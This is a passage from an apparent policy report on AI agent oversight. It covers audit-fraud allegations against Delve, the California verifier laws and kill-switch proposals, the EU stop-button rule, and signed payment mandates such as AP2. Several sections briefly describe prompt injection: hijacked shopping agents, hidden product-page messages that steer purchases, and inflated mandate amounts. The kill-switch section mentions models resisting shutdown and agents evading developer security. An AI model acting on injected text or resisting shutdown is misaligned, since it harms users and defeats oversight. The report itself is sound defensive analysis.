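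The other document is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023 for organisations that develop or use AI. To conform, an organisation must have a policy on AI, make named people responsible for it, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The certificate attests that this management system meets the standard within a stated scope, but it doesn't cover how a particular agent behaves. The refund agent's vendor could record the risk that fraudsters might talk the agent into a large refund, decide to accept that risk, and still conform.

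These documents are evidence about the organisation that maintains a limit, which matters because a well-tested cap is only as reliable as the procedure for changing it. But a buyer who sees a page of badges may wrongly assume that one of them covers the agent's behaviour.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software that was supposed to get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits in days. In March 2026, an anonymous customer using the name DeepDelver accused it of faking the results. DeepDelver's evidence came largely from a leaked Delve spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft audit reports.

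The central allegation in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) is that the company Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that willing audit firms signed them. Some draft reports contained the tests, results and final opinion before the customer had described its company. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained the same passage about endpoint security. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied invented board minutes and security exercises, which customers could accept with a click.

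Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied this. Delve said it only provides software and draft reports, and that licensed auditors independently test the controls and issue the final reports. It said similar wording is normal when many companies follow one standard, and that its sample minutes were templates for customers to edit.

A second reply was more contrite and more combative. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the chief executive, wrote that the company had grown fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting any automation that touched auditors' work. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen internal data for a smear campaign. In April, The Tech (2026), the student newspaper of MIT,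 where Delve's founders had studied, reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed the company from its programme. One founder described this as "parting ways".

Both sides therefore agree that the spreadsheet came from Delve, that Delve supplied draft reports and templates, and that it changed its procedures after the accusations. They disagree about what the auditors did before they signed. If Kaushik is right about how the data got out, that is a serious matter for the person who took it, but it doesn't affect whether the reports were honest.

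Delve's defence explains some of the similarities better than others. Companies that adopt the same list of controls will have reports with much the same list and perhaps the same tests, but they shouldn't all have the same results. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II drafts stated that during the audit period no security incident had occurred, no significant change had affected key staff and no customer had left. If each company had a 99% chance of avoiding a significant change in key staff during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. At 95%, which is still generous for start-ups, it would be less than two in a million.

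These were drafts, so an auditor could have corrected them later. DeepDelver compared a few with the final reports and found no difference except the auditor's signature. That is too few to show what happened in hundreds of audits. But Delve itself says the customer edits a draft report before the auditor tests the controls, which is strange if the draft already contains the test results. The documents make it hard to believe that auditors based these conclusions on their own tests. They don't prove that every auditor signed without checking, or that the founders intended a fraud.

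Delve's low price should have been a warning. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked $15,000 for a SOC 2 audit, then came down to $6,000 and included a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by specialists). That price would pay the specialists at most $30 an hour, with nothing left for the audits. DeepDelver's company allegedly received an automated scan instead of the test. In Gujarat, the going rate for pollution audits was also lower than the cost of doing the work.

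DeepDelver is not a neutral witness. By its own account, its company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, gave customers false answers based on them and kept quiet in the hope of winning their business. That admission is also the clearest evidence in the story of how the incentives worked. The company, as the vendor, wanted a quick pass, and Delve and the audit firms wanted the fee, so none of them had an immediate reason to complain about an easy audit. The buyers who relied on the report had not chosen the auditor and couldn't see its work.

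Those buyers may also be liable if the certifications are flawed, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Honest vendors also have trouble showing that their controls are real. Scape told its users in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed and worked independently of Delve. That may well be true, but a vendor with no controls could make the same claim.

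Mondaq advises buyers to check a report's scope and dates, ask who did the audit, and be curious when dozens of organisations all report zero incidents. The first two are easy, but the last is almost impossible for an ordinary buyer, who sees only one report, in which a small company had no incidents for three months. The pattern became visible only when someone compared hundreds of reports. A certification scheme for agents could require auditors to file every report, including the failures, with a body that routinely compares them.

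### Where paying your own certifier has worked

Seller-pays certification doesn't always fail. Edelman also examined the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a programme of the Better Business Bureau, which charged fees similar to TRUSTe's but checked applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Of the 287 BBBOnLine sites he examined, 3 were untrustworthy, or about 1%. This could be luck, since a random group of that size would include three or fewer untrustworthy sites about 7% of the time. But the data show no sign that BBBOnLine attracted untrustworthy sites as TRUSTe did.

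But hardly anyone wanted the stricter seal. BBBOnLine had issued only 631, had a backlog of applications and eventually closed the programme to newcomers. If customers treat two seals as equal, a website will sensibly buy the one that is quicker to get.

Product-safety laboratories have avoided this fate for more than a century. The best known, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), began in 1894 with backing from American fire insurers. Manufacturers pay UL to test samples of their electrical goods and later inspect their factories, often without notice. They could look for a more lenient laboratory, but many large American retailers refuse to stock electrical goods without a mark they recognise, and federal rules require a recognised laboratory's approval for many kinds of equipment used at work. People who would suffer from a fire decide which marks count, even though manufacturers pay for them,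 so a manufacturer gains nothing from a cheap mark that retailers and inspectors reject.

The evidence for this explanation is historical, and much weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment. Better engineering and stricter building codes also made electrical goods safer, so the laboratories were responsible for only part of the improvement.

Another advantage of electrical goods is that their worst failures are easy to notice. A toaster that starts a fire damages the kitchen and often survives with the laboratory's mark still on it. The insurer who pays for the kitchen can complain to the laboratory or stop trusting its mark. Breaches of a refund limit are much easier to miss, so somebody would have to look for them, for example by having testers pose as fraudsters to certified agents at random times of the year.

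Insurers, software marketplaces and large corporate customers could do for agents what retailers do for toasters, if they were willing to reject weak certificates. DeepDelver's account suggests that some already reject them. Many customers of DeepDelver's company accepted the SOC 2 report without reading it, but a few asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it couldn't satisfy them. This is awkward for AIUC-1, because its promoters advertise that its audit report replaces about 70% of such correspondence, and in DeepDelver's case the correspondence was the check that worked.

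## State-approved verifiers: California, Connecticut and the regulatory-market idea

Retailers and fire insurers gave safety marks on electrical goods their value by rejecting marks they didn't trust. A government could do something similar for AI by deciding which private verifiers to recognize. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws along these lines on 9 September 2026. They don't require AI companies to hire a verifier, and they are considerably less demanding than the theory behind them. The state has yet to approve a verifier.

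### Private regulators with public targets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out that theory in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and can't revise them fast enough. They propose instead that the government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

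Suppose the government limits refund agents to one unauthorised payment per million requests. One private regulator might require a cap in software outside the model. Another might let vendors build their agents as they like but monitor every payment as it happens. A vendor would pick whichever was cheaper for its product, so regulators would have a reason to invent cheaper methods of control.

Private regulators would also have a reason to be lenient. To counter this, Hadfield and Clark would have the government keep measuring results, with the power to revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target. They rely on the same threat to prevent capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the companies it oversees. The threat is only credible if there are several private regulators, because a government can hardly close the only one.

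How well this works depends on how often the government notices bad work. Suppose a private regulator's licence is worth $3 million in future profit, a careful assessment costs $80,000 more than a superficial one, and a superficial one misses a serious problem 10% of the time. If the government detects a quarter of these misses and revokes the licence each time, a superficial assessment costs the regulator $75,000 on average, slightly less than the $80,000 it saves. If leniency also attracts $150,000 of extra business, the government would have to detect more than three quarters of the misses to make superficial assessments unprofitable. These figures are invented, but real governments rarely detect close to that share.

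Private regulators' results are even harder for a government to judge when the risk is a rare disaster. It can count unauthorised refunds but not catastrophes that have never happened, so it would have to judge the regulators by their methods. That takes expertise, and governments were supposed to need private regulators because they lack it.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled such a market mathematically in *Both Eyes Open* and concluded that a government could easily pay private regulators the wrong way. If it rewards them only for catching unsafe companies, the companies adapt to how hard regulators look, and regulators gain little from looking harder. In the model, a better scheme is to pay regulators by default and withhold the money when they miss something they should have caught, though this again requires somebody to discover the misses.

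Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored one of the two California laws, promotes a voluntary version. Companies decide whether to submit to a verifier, and the state encourages them to do so by offering some protection in court. This is much easier to pass than a mandate, but it lets careless companies stay out.

### How SB 813 lost its reward

Fathom's bill, SB 813, originally offered developers strong legal protection for getting their products certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the amendments, describes an early version in which the state's attorney general would approve private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. They would certify AI models and applications, and withdraw certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, the court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care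 unless the claimant proved otherwise.

That presumption could have saved developers a lot of money. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of a $50 million lawsuit, and the presumption cuts the claimant's chance of winning from 40% to 15%. The certificate then saves the developer $250,000 a year on average. But a certificate from the most lenient approved certifier would save as much as one from the strictest, so the developer would have a strong reason to look for a lenient one.

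Legislators removed the presumption and replaced the certifiers with independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the state has recognised as experts in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

A law-firm guide on Mondaq says the meaning of this phrase is unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. They may, but the wording doesn't favour the defendant, because an audit counts whatever its result. For example, an auditor might report in June that customers can get round the refund agent's $100 cap by asking for vouchers. If the vendor ignores the report and a fraudster uses the trick in August, the shop's lawyers would want to show the jury the audit as evidence that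 the vendor had been told about the flaw.

The weaker clause is probably the better one. A presumption would have let even a superficial certificate shift the burden of proof. Now a vendor has to persuade a court that its audit was relevant to what went wrong, which is easier if the audit included attempts to break the refund cap. But the benefit is so uncertain that few vendors may be willing to pay for an audit.

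### What the two laws require

The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors whether or not they want to become IVOs. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must show their registration number in advertisements. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

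An auditor may not take on a client if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. According to Mondaq, it also may not evaluate its own earlier work or staff the audit with anyone who was responsible for the audit's subject matter at the client within the previous 12 months. The ban on evaluating one's own work is a good rule, but it could cause problems for a certifier that, like AIUC, helps vendors close gaps and then judges the result.

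An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply to the client as soon as the audit ends, unless the state treats this as a breach of the general rule on conflicts.

A larger problem for buyers is that an audit is covered only if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI product needs to comply with state law. Unless a California law requires the refund agent's cap, a test of the cap isn't a covered audit, so the tester doesn't have to register or follow the independence rules. A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", so that draft would have been more useful to the shop.

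The definition fits the largest AI developers better, because an existing California law, SB 53, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. An auditor who checked whether a developer followed its framework would be doing a covered audit. If the framework had a procedure for shutting down a model, the audit could include that too.

IVO status under SB 813 is optional. The state must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from its clients' control. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, but only at reasonable market rates and never on terms that depend on the result.

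This rules out the crudest form of corruption but not the usual one, because an IVO with a fixed fee can still lose next year's contract if it annoys the client. "Reasonable market rates" may not be reassuring either, since the market rate for pollution audits in Gujarat was too low to pay for the measurements. SB 813 lets the state suspend or terminate an IVO's status, but it doesn't impose fines for bad work or make an IVO compensate anyone who relied on a false assessment.

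The state may not learn much about the audits themselves. Each IVO must submit a yearly report on its standards and methods and on any changes to its funding, its governance or the details in its application. The report need not state how many systems the IVO assessed or how many of them failed. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their audit reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq, so an investigator could compare them after a scandal. Comparing them routinely would be better, because the pattern at Delve came to light only after hundreds of reports leaked.

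SB 813 also directs the state to accept existing audits that meet its requirements. Mondaq mentions SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 as candidates, but a company would still have to fill any gaps. This avoids duplicate work, but neither audit is good evidence of how an agent behaves under attack. Much will depend on the criteria, which the state must develop with working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how models fail, but their employers all have an interest in cheap audits.

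### The kill switch

Newsom sped up the timetable on 18 September. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 rather than the start of 2028. The agency must set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027, more than a year ahead of the deadline in AB 1405. An IVO's first yearly report is due no sooner than 12 months after the state designates the organization, so the public is unlikely to see one before mid-2028.

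The order also commissioned recommendations on four possible changes to the law:

- placing IVOs inside the laboratories of the largest developers to carry out periodic audits;
- having IVOs verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an IVO verifying on an ongoing basis that it works;
- making developers report more kinds of incident in which they lose control of a model.

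Under the order's wording, a private IVO would do the verifying, although some accounts, including Mondaq's, call this a government-verified kill switch. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out that the order didn't require anyone to build one. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. The new order cites AI agents that defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, some of them undetected for months.

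The proposal is the most direct attempt so far to have a third party certify that someone can withdraw an AI system's autonomy. It is stricter than AIUC-1, which makes a stop control optional and doesn't require anyone to test it. But the order left the experts with the hard part of deciding what counts as a working stop control.

A verifier would have to measure how long the off switch takes to reach every copy of the model, including those on other companies' computers. If a developer runs 50,000 copies and the switch stops 99.9% of them within a minute, 50 are still running. That might be fine for a model that writes advertisements but a serious failure for one breaking into a bank. The verifier would also have to check that the switch works when the model tries to prevent the shutdown. A switch controlled by the developer can't reach a stolen copy running elsewhere.

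The agency delivered its recommendations in November, with advice from four experts, including Hadfield. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would replace much of the voluntary scheme with a compulsory one. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* give more detail on how it would work.

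| | California law in December 2026 | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment | Voluntary | Compulsory for major developers, from training to deployment |
| Who chooses the verifier | The company | Possibly the state |
| What the state sees | A yearly report on each IVO's methods | Unredacted findings from each assessment |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 48 hours |
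| Ability to shut down a model | No requirement to demonstrate it | Developers must demonstrate it |
| Emergency shutdown order | The state can't issue one | The state could, with immediate effect |

State officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The developer would have to comply at once but could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. That limit matters because many customers may depend on the same model. Cutting the model's internet access, for example, might stop an attack without disabling a hospital's software.

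A faster reporting deadline makes this power much more useful. A state that hears about an incident 15 days later can investigate it but probably can't prevent the damage. Sending officials an IVO's unredacted findings would help too, because they would otherwise depend on the developer's own account of an emergency.

These recommendations have no legal force. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with it on "real shutdown authority". In the statement CalMatters quotes, Anthropic welcomed the attention to independent evaluation but did not endorse the shutdown power.

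Even if all this becomes law, it won't give the shop with the refund agent a tested stop button. The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, which California law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage or theft. The shop needs to stop one agent within seconds, without asking the state to shut down a model that thousands of other businesses use.

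### Connecticut, Illinois and Washington

Connecticut's pilot is closer to Fathom's proposal. It allows up to five IVOs and gives their verification some effect in court. A small pilot makes sense because a state can examine five verifiers more thoroughly than fifty. But it weakens the threat of revocation that Hadfield and Clark rely on. If one of the five serves 40% of the market, revoking its approval would leave many companies looking for a new verifier at once, so the state may hesitate to do it.

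Virginia has chosen to study the idea first, while Illinois's approach is mandatory audits. A mandate prevents TRUSTe's problem, where the companies that most needed to appear trustworthy were the most eager to apply. But it doesn't make the audits honest, as Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits showed.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that California's laws are a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. She also said that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. States therefore have reason to settle their standards before making audits compulsory. Otherwise, a vendor could satisfy the mandate by paying someone to check whatever was easiest.

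Business groups complain, with some justification, that separate state schemes will fragment the market. Suppose an audit costs $100,000 and four states each require their own, although 80% of the work is the same. A vendor that sells in all four pays $400,000. If the states accepted each other's audits for the common part, the vendor would pay for that part only once, and its total would fall to $160,000. California's instruction to reuse existing audits partly addresses this problem, and no vendor has to take on the expense under a voluntary scheme. The complaint is much stronger against compulsory audits, including those that California is now considering.

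A single federal scheme would solve the problem, and OpenAI said in a statement quoted by CIO Dive that it would prefer independent assessments to be required nationally. The FRONTIER Act, the federal proposal in this area, has not become law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects the president to veto a strong AI bill. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, so overriding a veto would take up to 40 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks kill switches might attract that much support but is less sure of this than of support for measures against model theft.

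### The European stop button

The European Union already has a general law requiring some AI systems to have a stop control. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and some police work. The people overseeing such a system must be able to override its output and stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". Oversight must also match the system's risks and level of autonomy.

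The requirement for a safe state is a useful addition to the California proposals. A recruitment agent that stops halfway through rejecting 500 applicants could leave some with both an offer and a rejection. But Article 14 sets no time limit, so a vendor has to decide how quickly the agent must stop.

The provider also usually decides whether it has complied. For recruitment, credit and most other uses on the high-risk list, the Act lets the provider carry out its own conformity assessment. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a declaration, not a certification. The main exception on the list is biometric identification, which requires an outside assessor unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards. AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through that approval.

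Where the Act requires an outside assessor, the provider can usually choose which one. For biometric systems meant for police or immigration authorities, a public authority does the assessment. European legislators evidently saw that letting providers choose their assessor could be a problem, but they removed that choice only for a few sensitive uses.

The Act has two advantages over a voluntary certificate. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, and authorities can fine it or take its product off the market if its declaration is false. But none of this protects buyers yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The refund agent probably falls outside both groups.

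### Would compulsory insurance work better?

An essay from the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, addresses the IVO model's greatest weakness, which is that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so verifiers would compete to please them. The essay, written when SB 813 appeared to have failed, proposes that governments require developers to carry liability insurance instead. Unlike a verifier, an insurer that is lenient with a dangerous developer has to pay for the resulting harm.

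The signed version of SB 813 doesn't resolve this objection, because a developer can still replace an IVO it dislikes. Rif Saurous, who works for the nonprofit evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. Even an evaluator that charged nothing would face this pressure, because it needs access to the models to do its job.

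The November recommendation that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors is a much better answer. A verifier that gets its work from the state doesn't need to please the developer. Random assignment was also one part of the successful reform in Gujarat. Another recommendation, a state surcharge on auditors' fees to fund a public computing service, could work against this one. If the surcharge is a percentage, developers will pay a larger surcharge for a thorough audit than for a quick one.

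Compulsory insurance would work well for moderate losses that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. If refund agents caused thousands of small claims a year, insurers would soon know which safeguards reduced them. They would charge less for an agent with a cap enforced by outside software, so the vendor would have a reason to build one even if no shop asked about it.

Insurers have far less incentive to reduce the risk of catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and the law requires $100 million of cover. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $100,000. It wouldn't spend $1 million on an inspection that removed the risk entirely, although society would gain ten times that amount. Raising the required cover would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to provide. Insurers would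 also have no past claims to use in setting the premium.

Insurance also depends on liability law, because an insurer has no reason to prevent harm its client doesn't have to pay for. If the refund agent's terms of service leave the shop responsible for every mistake, the vendor's insurer won't care much about the cap. A legislature would have to decide which losses developers must bear before requiring them to insure against those losses. It would also have to set a minimum amount of cover, or careless developers would buy the policy that covers the least.

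The two approaches are more compatible than the essay's "instead" suggests. An insurer has to find out whether an agent's limits hold, and most insurers don't employ people who can test those limits by attacking the agent. They could hire IVOs to do it. An IVO would then rely for future work on a company that loses money when an assessment is wrong, and the developer could no longer pick a lenient IVO. For risks too large to insure, the state would have to choose the verifier.

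## Signed spending mandates: limits checked at each payment

An insurer or a state that picks the verifier still relies on an inspection done before the agent starts work. Payments allow a stronger check, because merchants and card networks already handle every card purchase and can refuse each one that breaks the customer's limit. To do this, they need the limit in a form that the agent can carry but can't alter. Mandates are meant to provide this through a digitally signed permission that states what an agent may do for a person, up to what amount and until when.

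A digital signature is a code that someone computes from a document using a secret key. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed or if a different secret key produced the code.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model reads. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary software, not a model, to do all the checking. The shop with the refund agent wanted the same kind of outside enforcement, but under AP2 other companies provide it.

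### One purchase through AP2

In the documentation's sample purchase, a person wants a pair of limited-edition trainers for at most $200 and won't be there when the agent buys them.

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable items (`checkout.line_items`) and shops (`checkout.allowed_merchants`). The Payment Mandate sets the maximum price (`payment.amount_range`, with a `max` of 20000 cents) and says who may receive the money (`payment.allowed_payees`). Both contain the agent's public key (`cnf`) and expire after an hour (`exp`).
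2. The person reads the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no AI model controls, and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. Software behind that screen signs them, and the person leaves.
3. The agent fills a basket. The merchant signs a description of the order, which comes to $199.
4. The agent writes two "closed" mandates for this exact order and signs them with its own key. The Payment Mandate states the `payee`, the `payment_amount`, the `payment_instrument` and a `transaction_id`, which is a short code computed from the merchant's signed order. The Checkout Mandate contains the same code as its `checkout_hash`, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order.
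5. The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks the signatures and compares the order with every limit, sometimes together with the card network. It then releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent gives the merchant the token and both Checkout Mandates. The merchant confirms that the basket matches them and starts the payment, and its payment processor checks the Payment Mandate again.
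7. The processor signs a Payment Receipt and the merchant signs a Checkout Receipt. Each has a `status` and a `reference` to the closed mandate, so either party can later show what it accepted.

If the trainers cost $201, the provider refuses and returns a signed error. Software must also refuse if it doesn't recognise a type of limit, so a merchant with an old system can't ignore a new restriction. After a refusal, the merchant can ask the person to come back and approve the order directly.

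One of the protocol's three weaknesses is that the agent's vendor may be the party that signs. AP2 allows a bank or wallet to vouch for the person's approval, but it also allows the vendor to sign with its own key after its app has shown the person the mandate. Merchants then have to trust the vendor's word that the person agreed. The vendor signed the sample mandate in this way.

The $200 limit also applies to each payment. The non-AI part of the agent's own software is mainly responsible for enforcing the rule against using a mandate twice. Under the specification, credential providers and networks "may" reject a second use but don't have to. If the vendor built its software badly and the providers didn't track which mandates had been used, a hijacked agent could buy two pairs for $398. For repeat purchases, the person can add a limit on total spending (`payment.budget`), but then somebody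 has to track how much has been spent.

The remaining weakness is an inconsistency in the documentation, which defines the maximum price in whole cents but gives it as 100.50 in one example. A verifier that read the sample's 20000 as dollars would accept a payment a hundred times too large. This should be easy to fix before a final version, but it shows why verifiers that enforce the same limit need to be checked with the same tests.

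### What the card networks sign

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent, which has much the same structure as AP2. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead shows a merchant that a website visitor is an approved agent and not a malicious bot.

| Scheme | What carries a signature | Who can check it | Published status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The person's limits and the agent's exact order | Merchant, credential provider, card network and payment processor | Version 0.2, a pre-release |
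| Verifiable Intent | The person's card credential, the person's limits and the agent's exact order | The network checks the payment, and the merchant checks the basket | Draft version 0.1 |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's request to the merchant's website | Merchant, or the company that runs its web infrastructure | Specification and sample code available to merchants |

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) gives the example of a person asking an agent to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from one named shop. Software can enforce the amount and the shop. Product name, brand, colour and size are only "informational context", so an agent that bought a child's racket might pass every automatic check. The person's permission is valid for between 24 hours and 30 days, while each order the agent signs under it is valid for about five minutes.

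Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that a merchant checks an agent's signature with the agent's public key. The merchant also consults Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. This is a "know your agent" check, named after banks' "know your customer" checks. It helps a merchant decide which agents to let in, but a well-identified agent can still overspend. It also raises the old question of whether to trust the certifier, because the registry is only as good as Visa's reasons for admitting an agent. Visa earns more when more purchases go through its network, though a wave of fraud would also hurt it.

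In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, took over both AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for common standards. One working group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, deals with how people delegate tasks and how services recognise agents. Mastercard and Visa chair another, which is writing the payment specifications (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Having two rival networks in charge makes both more likely to accept the result, but consumers have no comparable role.

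There is little evidence of actual use. Mastercard completed some agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) announced that Mastercard also planned to build Verifiable Intent into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents. AP2's sample programs use simulated payment companies and move no real money.

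Merchants also face many competing protocols, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises them not to wait for a single winner. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International are trying to make their protocols work together.

### Cancelling a mandate at 10:00

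Suppose a person discovers at 10:00 that somebody has hijacked her agent, and she cancels its mandate. The mandate allows payments of up to $200 each until noon, with no limit on the total. Just before 10:00, a status service told a merchant that the mandate was valid, and the merchant relies on that answer for 15 minutes. If the agent makes one $200 purchase a minute, the merchant will accept 15 of them, the last at 10:14, and she will lose $3,000 after cancelling.

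| Arrangement | Last purchase accepted | Spending after cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant trusts a status check for 15 minutes | 10:14 | $3,000 |
| The same, but the mandate expires at 10:05 | 10:04 | $1,000 |
| The same 15 minutes, but the network enforces a $200 total | 10:14 at the latest | $200, minus anything spent earlier |
| The merchant checks the status before every payment | None after 10:00 | $0 |

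A single-use rule would reduce the $3,000 to $200 at this merchant. But if five merchants each accepted the mandate once and didn't share records, the agent could still spend $1,000. Only a running total across all five would keep the loss to $200.

Short expiry is the simplest protection, because it works even if a cancellation never reaches anyone. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task. That works well for buying trainers on sale this afternoon, but not for an agent that watches for a cheap flight all month. If a person cancels a 30-day permission on its second day, expiry alone leaves her exposed for another four weeks.

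A live check closes the gap, but if the status service fails, the merchant must either turn away honest customers or go back to relying on earlier checks. The network is a natural place for the check, because the cardholder's bank already approves most card payments as they happen. Someone still has to tell the network about the cancellation, though, and AP2's documentation describes no procedure for doing so. The person can always freeze her card, but that would block all her other purchases on it as well as the agent's.

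Even a perfect system can't recall a payment that has gone through. IETF's *Revocation Statement* (2026), an individual's proposal to the internet standards body, points out that issuing a cancellation doesn't prove that every party saw it, and that a late one can't undo what an agent has already done. But cancelling a mandate has an advantage over the kill switch that California is considering, because it can block payments without anyone having to reach the agent, even if the agent keeps running.

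Limits on total spending are harder to check than limits on a single payment, because each merchant sees only its own sales. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes an agent that makes repeated $70 purchases under a monthly limit. If the limit is $250, the fourth purchase breaks it by bringing the total to $280, even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong.

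EMVCo, the body that manages the chip-card standards, proposed a solution in a draft framework that was open for comment until 30 September 2026. Its "Intent Services" would give merchants, banks and networks a shared record of what the consumer authorised and the current status of that authority. This is probably the right answer for budgets, but it would weaken privacy by collecting a person's purchases and plans in one place. AP2 and Verifiable Intent, by contrast, are designed to show each party only the details it needs.

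### What a mandate proves

A valid mandate proves that the holder of a particular key granted a specific authority. If the key sits on the person's own device and needs her fingerprint, this is good evidence that she granted it herself. The closed mandate and receipts prove which order the agent made and who accepted it. These records are much better evidence than a vendor's log because several companies with different interests have signed them.

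Passing these checks doesn't prove that the agent chose well. IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), another individual's proposal, explicitly makes no claim that an action authorised under its scheme was "safe, lawful, or successfully executed". For example, $199 trainers in the wrong width pass the same checks as the right ones, unless the mandate lists the exact size.

It also does not prove that nobody manipulated the agent within the limit. A shop could hide a message in its product page that persuades agents to ignore an equally good pair at $149. AP2's designers accept this and argue that the limits bound the damage. The limits do bound each customer's loss, which is $50 here, but they do much less to limit a fraudster's profit. A shop that tricks 10,000 agents this way gains $500,000 without breaching any mandate, and few of the victims would notice.

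The hardest thing to prove is that the user understood what she signed. In AP2, the agent drafts the mandate that is supposed to limit it, so a hijacked agent could ask for $2,000 instead of $200 and count on the user to miss the extra zero. The trusted surface guarantees that she is shown the true figure, but not that she reads it. Approval fatigue is probably a smaller risk here than with Claude Code's constant prompts, because one mandate can cover a whole errand. It would return if agents asked for a new mandate every few minutes.

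A mandate also identifies a key, not the program that uses it. The vendor could switch to a different model the next day and keep using the same key. Detecting the switch would require something like hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of the software it has loaded.

### Agents that shop in the user's own browser

All of this assumes that the agent presents a mandate. Many agents instead operate the user's web browser, where she has already logged in to shops and saved her card. When the agent clicks "buy", the purchase looks to the merchant like an ordinary customer's.

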